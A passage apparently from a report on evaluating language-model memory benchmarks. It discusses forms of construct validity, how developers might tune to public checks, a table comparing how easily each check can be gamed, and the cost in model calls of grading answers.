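A benchmark with a perfect answer key can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, describes several forms of construct validity, which expose different weaknesses in memory benchmarks.

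A test has content validity if its tasks cover every important part of the ability. LoCoMo without its unanswerable questions lacks this, since knowing when the memory holds no answer is part of remembering accurately. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability. The systems in *HEAMS* kept nearly the same order across tests of recall, which is encouraging. Discriminant validity means that scores stay separate from those on tests of other abilities. LoCoMo does poorly here, because a stronger answering model can add 11 points with no memory system involved. Criterion validity means that scores are related to an outside result, such as the satisfaction that Sumida and colleagues measured.

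*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) turns the middle two into statistics. In the simplest version, each score is the sum of a shared ability, something specific to that test, and error. If several tests really measure memory, the shared ability should explain much of the variation between systems. Checking this requires running many systems on many tests under the same set-up, and *HEAMS* had only four memory systems. Tests can also agree because they share a flaw. If they all use the same lenient judge, a system that gives vague answers will do well on all of them.

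This approach helps most in choosing or designing a benchmark. It would not have caught the parser fault in Weft or the three rules in MemPalace.

### When the checks become targets

Once a check is public and passing it brings rewards, developers may tune for it too. This is a bigger problem for a fixed set of questions or wrong answers than for a procedure that produces new material each time. Kelly and colleagues published only about 20% of their prompts, so outsiders can see what the test is like but can't tune on most of it. A generator like Spencer's can supply new users, although a developer could still learn its 20 or so question templates.

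The pressure to inflate a score also depends on how people use it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes between tests developers use to check whether a change broke something, rankings that help users choose, and claims about what AI can do. A developer gains nothing by cheating on a private test for broken features, but has an incentive to cheat when the same score goes into an advertisement. A team should therefore keep some of its checks out of its marketing.

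| Check | How someone could game it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that ought to fail | A vendor has little to gain, because the result describes the benchmark | A few hours |
| Wrong answers for the judge | Fit the judge's prompt to a published set | New wrong answers for each use |
| Held-out and fresh questions | Look early, or learn the templates | New questions for each use |
| Swapping one part | Publish only the flattering comparisons | One run per combination |
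| Right, wrong and abstained | Exploit a bad key or judge | Almost nothing |
| Second measure | Choose one that flattery can raise | People's time |
| Error margins | Count repeated trials as new questions | Almost nothing |

Separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are relatively hard to game for what they cost. A system that guesses more will usually gain some right answers, but the published counts will also show more wrong ones. Fresh questions are even harder to game if an outsider writes them after the developer has frozen the system, because the developer can no longer tune the system to them. Human checks of real conversations are the hardest to game, since the only reliable way to do well is to remember what users said, but few small companies could afford them for every release.

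Grading and rechecking answers can take more language model calls than running the systems. In Spencer's original study, judging took about 15,000 calls and answering took 12,700. The later baselines and second judge added 18,721 calls, or 55% of all the calls in the original study. These additions showed that the new design was not clearly more accurate than reading everything.
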